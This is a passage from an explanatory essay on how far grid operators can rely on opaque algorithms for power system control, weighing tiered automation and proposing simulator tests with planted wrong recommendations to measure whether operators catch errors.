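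The main risk is that the limits leave something out, and engineers cannot prove that a list of limits is complete. Operators who no longer make the decisions will also lose practice at making them. This position is therefore most convincing where errors do little harm, a tested fallback exists and someone regularly runs the process without the program. Buying slightly too much reserve power does little harm, but wrongly opening a substation's busbars during a storm could do much more.

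The most cautious position is to keep opaque algorithms out of real-time control and use them only for forecasting, planning and maintenance. CISA and its partners come close to this position on using language models for safety decisions. Conventional controls can often do the fast work, such as the automatic reactor switching that Spain lacked in 2025. But even without learned controllers, operators may still be unable to follow the remaining controls, because fixed-logic programs can be opaque too. Learned forecasts can also still affect operation. If a demand forecast is 1,000 MW too low, operators may start the day with too few plants running.

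A grid operator can take a different approach to each task. It can leave the first seconds to simple, tested rules, use learned advice where people have minutes to check it, and allow automatic action where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed. The hardest cases are decisions that have serious consequences and are due within a few minutes, because an operator has enough time to be held responsible but perhaps not enough to understand the advice.

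Companies can test how well operators oversee an algorithm they cannot follow before relying on that oversight. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that institutions should have to produce evidence that people can do the supervising. Grid companies could gather this evidence in the training simulators they already have, by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones without telling operators when, and counting how many the operators reject in time. If 20 operators each met five planted errors and together caught 60 of the 100, their oversight would have let 40 through.
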